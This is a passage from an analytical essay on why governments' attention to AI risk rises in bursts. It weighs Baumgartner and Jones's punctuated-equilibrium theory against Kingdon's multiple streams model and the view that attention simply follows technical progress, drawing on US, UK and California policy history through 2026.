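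The objection is serious for the first two decades of the century but much weaker for the period since. Positive feedback requires outsiders to join in for their own reasons, and before 2023 few did, apart from the researchers who signed the 2015 letter. Such outsiders are easy to find from 2023 on. Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on a new subject. Marsha Blackburn saved the states' power to pass AI laws out of concern for children and musicians. Josh Hawley used a subcommittee on disaster management to investigate OpenAI. None of them belonged to the network or needed its money.

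### Explaining bursts afterwards

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They expect that some policy is almost always going through a punctuation, but cannot tell which will be next. Similarly, geologists know that small earthquakes are common and large ones rare, and can test this against long records, but cannot predict the day of the next large one.

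The comparison with earthquakes is fair for government as a whole but less helpful for a single issue. Seismologists can study thousands of earthquakes, and budget researchers can study thousands of yearly budget changes. Someone who studies only AI risk cannot predict when the next burst will come or use the distribution of past ones. They might then call every busy period a punctuation and every quiet one an equilibrium, so that nothing could count against the theory.

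Research on tobacco shows how easily scholars can agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was a punctuation, because they choose different years and measures. Shockley reviews three articles that political scientists published separately in 2006 on the 1998 settlement between American states and the cigarette companies. Michael Givel examined state policy from 1990 to 2003 and concluded that there had been no real punctuation, because policy still mostly favoured the industry. Robert Wood argued that there had been one, because the settlement changed the rules for selling and advertising cigarettes. Jeff Worsham started in 1945 and saw the settlement as the end of a decline that had begun with the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

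Researchers could disagree about 2023 in the same way. One who counted binding federal rules would find one important rule that lasted fifteen months. One who counted new institutions would find two government testing bodies that were still at work in 2026. Someone who began in 2015 could treat 2023 as one step in a longer rise. To make the theory testable, a researcher has to choose the measure before looking at the result. One demanding measure for AI risk would be whether any public body gained a lasting power over a frontier lab. By that measure, California had a punctuation in 2025, and the US federal government had not had one by December 2026.

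Shockley explains the trouble more generally. He distinguishes theories that describe how something changes from theories that explain why, and puts punctuated equilibrium in the first group. He quotes Baumgartner and Jones as writing that they focus "not on the reasons for these changes but on their consequences". His classification is a little harsh, since limited attention and positive feedback are causes. But he is right that the theory explains why a government acts at all much better than it explains what the government does. It can help explain why Congress turned to AI in September 2026, but it does little to explain why one pair of members proposed a kill switch and another a testing programme.

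The theory makes some predictions that a single history could contradict. It predicts that attention will rise before rules change, that venues that can act easily will respond before those that need broad agreement, and that institutions created during a burst of attention will outlast it. The history of AI risk fits these predictions reasonably well. Hearings and speeches came long before any statute, companies changed their policies faster than Congress changed the law, and the renamed safety institutes survived. But these are modest predictions, and other accounts of politics would make most of them too.

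### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known alternative comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who published it in 1984. His multiple streams model divides politics into three processes that run largely separately. Schiff, who used the model in his study of federal AI documents, describes them as follows:

- In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something that government should fix, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic.
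- In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions and gradually discard those that are impractical or clash with widely held values.
- In the political stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood make officials more or less willing to listen.

An issue reaches the agenda when a policy entrepreneur joins the three streams of problems, policies and politics during a short opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window. The entrepreneur usually has a solution ready and has been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

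Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, applied the model to AI risk several years before governments took much interest. They complained that researchers had proposed many policies without studying how any of them might pass. They wrote that a condition becomes a policy problem only when people find it intolerable and government is both able and generally entitled to act on it. They also sensibly suggested drawing up a list of politically useful indicators. AI risk has no accepted measure like the monthly or yearly unemployment and crime figures that can alarm a legislator, so its advocates have depended on incidents, letters and resignations.

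Perry and Uuk expected the type of policy to determine the type of politics. They predicted that a guaranteed income would divide the whole country because it moves money between classes, while safety standards would interest mainly regulators, experts and companies. This was fairly accurate up to 2025. Voters paid little attention to extinction risk, and the fight over SB 1047 was largely among specialists and firms.

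Kingdon's model also fits the autumn of 2026 well. Most of the main bills on AI risk existed before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the idea of a kill switch had been in SB 1047 two years earlier. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks, which the labs had already invented, compulsory. In each case, the solution existed before the opportunity to adopt it. Baumgartner and Jones say less about where solutions come from.

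Punctuated equilibrium explains change over decades better than Kingdon's model of policy windows does. Kingdon's model does not explain why a subject might get little attention for forty years, or how an agency founded in one burst of attention limits the choices in the next. The two theories are also less separate than textbooks suggest. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers who use punctuated equilibrium are "still somewhat vague" about what first shifts attention, and that most of them borrow Kingdon's windows to explain it.

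Kingdon's theory would gain support if existing committees passed a law soon after a new incident, using a text drafted before it and describing the danger much as they always had. The proposal and the opportunity would then have been enough, without a new policy image or venue.

### The plain view: better AI

Many people would say that neither model is necessary, and that people worried more about AI because AI got better. On this view, researchers lost their doubts when deep learning began to work, and politicians lost theirs when they tried ChatGPT. The bursts of attention followed bursts of progress in the technology.

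There is some evidence that technology often advances in bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.7 million records of electronic components to follow 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips. They counted an advance whenever the best products improved on the previous record by more than about 26 percent. Nearly 78 percent of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. On average, 79 percent of the gain over the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. Components are not AI models, but the finding exposes a gap in the usual argument. Sudden attention may be a proportionate response to a sudden change, so it does not show that people were overreacting after years of neglect.

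The same researchers tried to forecast the next advance for a larger set of 204 capabilities. Adding twenty measures of the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts from past advances alone. The timing of bursts in technology may therefore be about as hard to predict as the timing of bursts in politics. If so, the plain view has no advantage in predicting when governments will act unless someone can first predict advances in the technology.

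The main weakness of attributing these changes to progress in AI is that some came without matching progress, such as the philosophers' work in the 2000s and much of the surge in official attention during 2023. Governments also acted differently when faced with the same technology. In 2025, as models continued to improve, the United States removed its federal reporting rule, California added a reporting duty of its own, and the European Union's rules for the most powerful models took effect.

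The plain view would gain support if governments with very different parties and institutions tightened their rules at about the same time after the same technical advance. Punctuated equilibrium would gain support if a new committee began to describe the danger in its own terms and official activity then rose during a year with little technical progress and no serious incident. A select committee in the next Congress could be that new committee, but AI is improving too quickly to expect a year of little progress soon.
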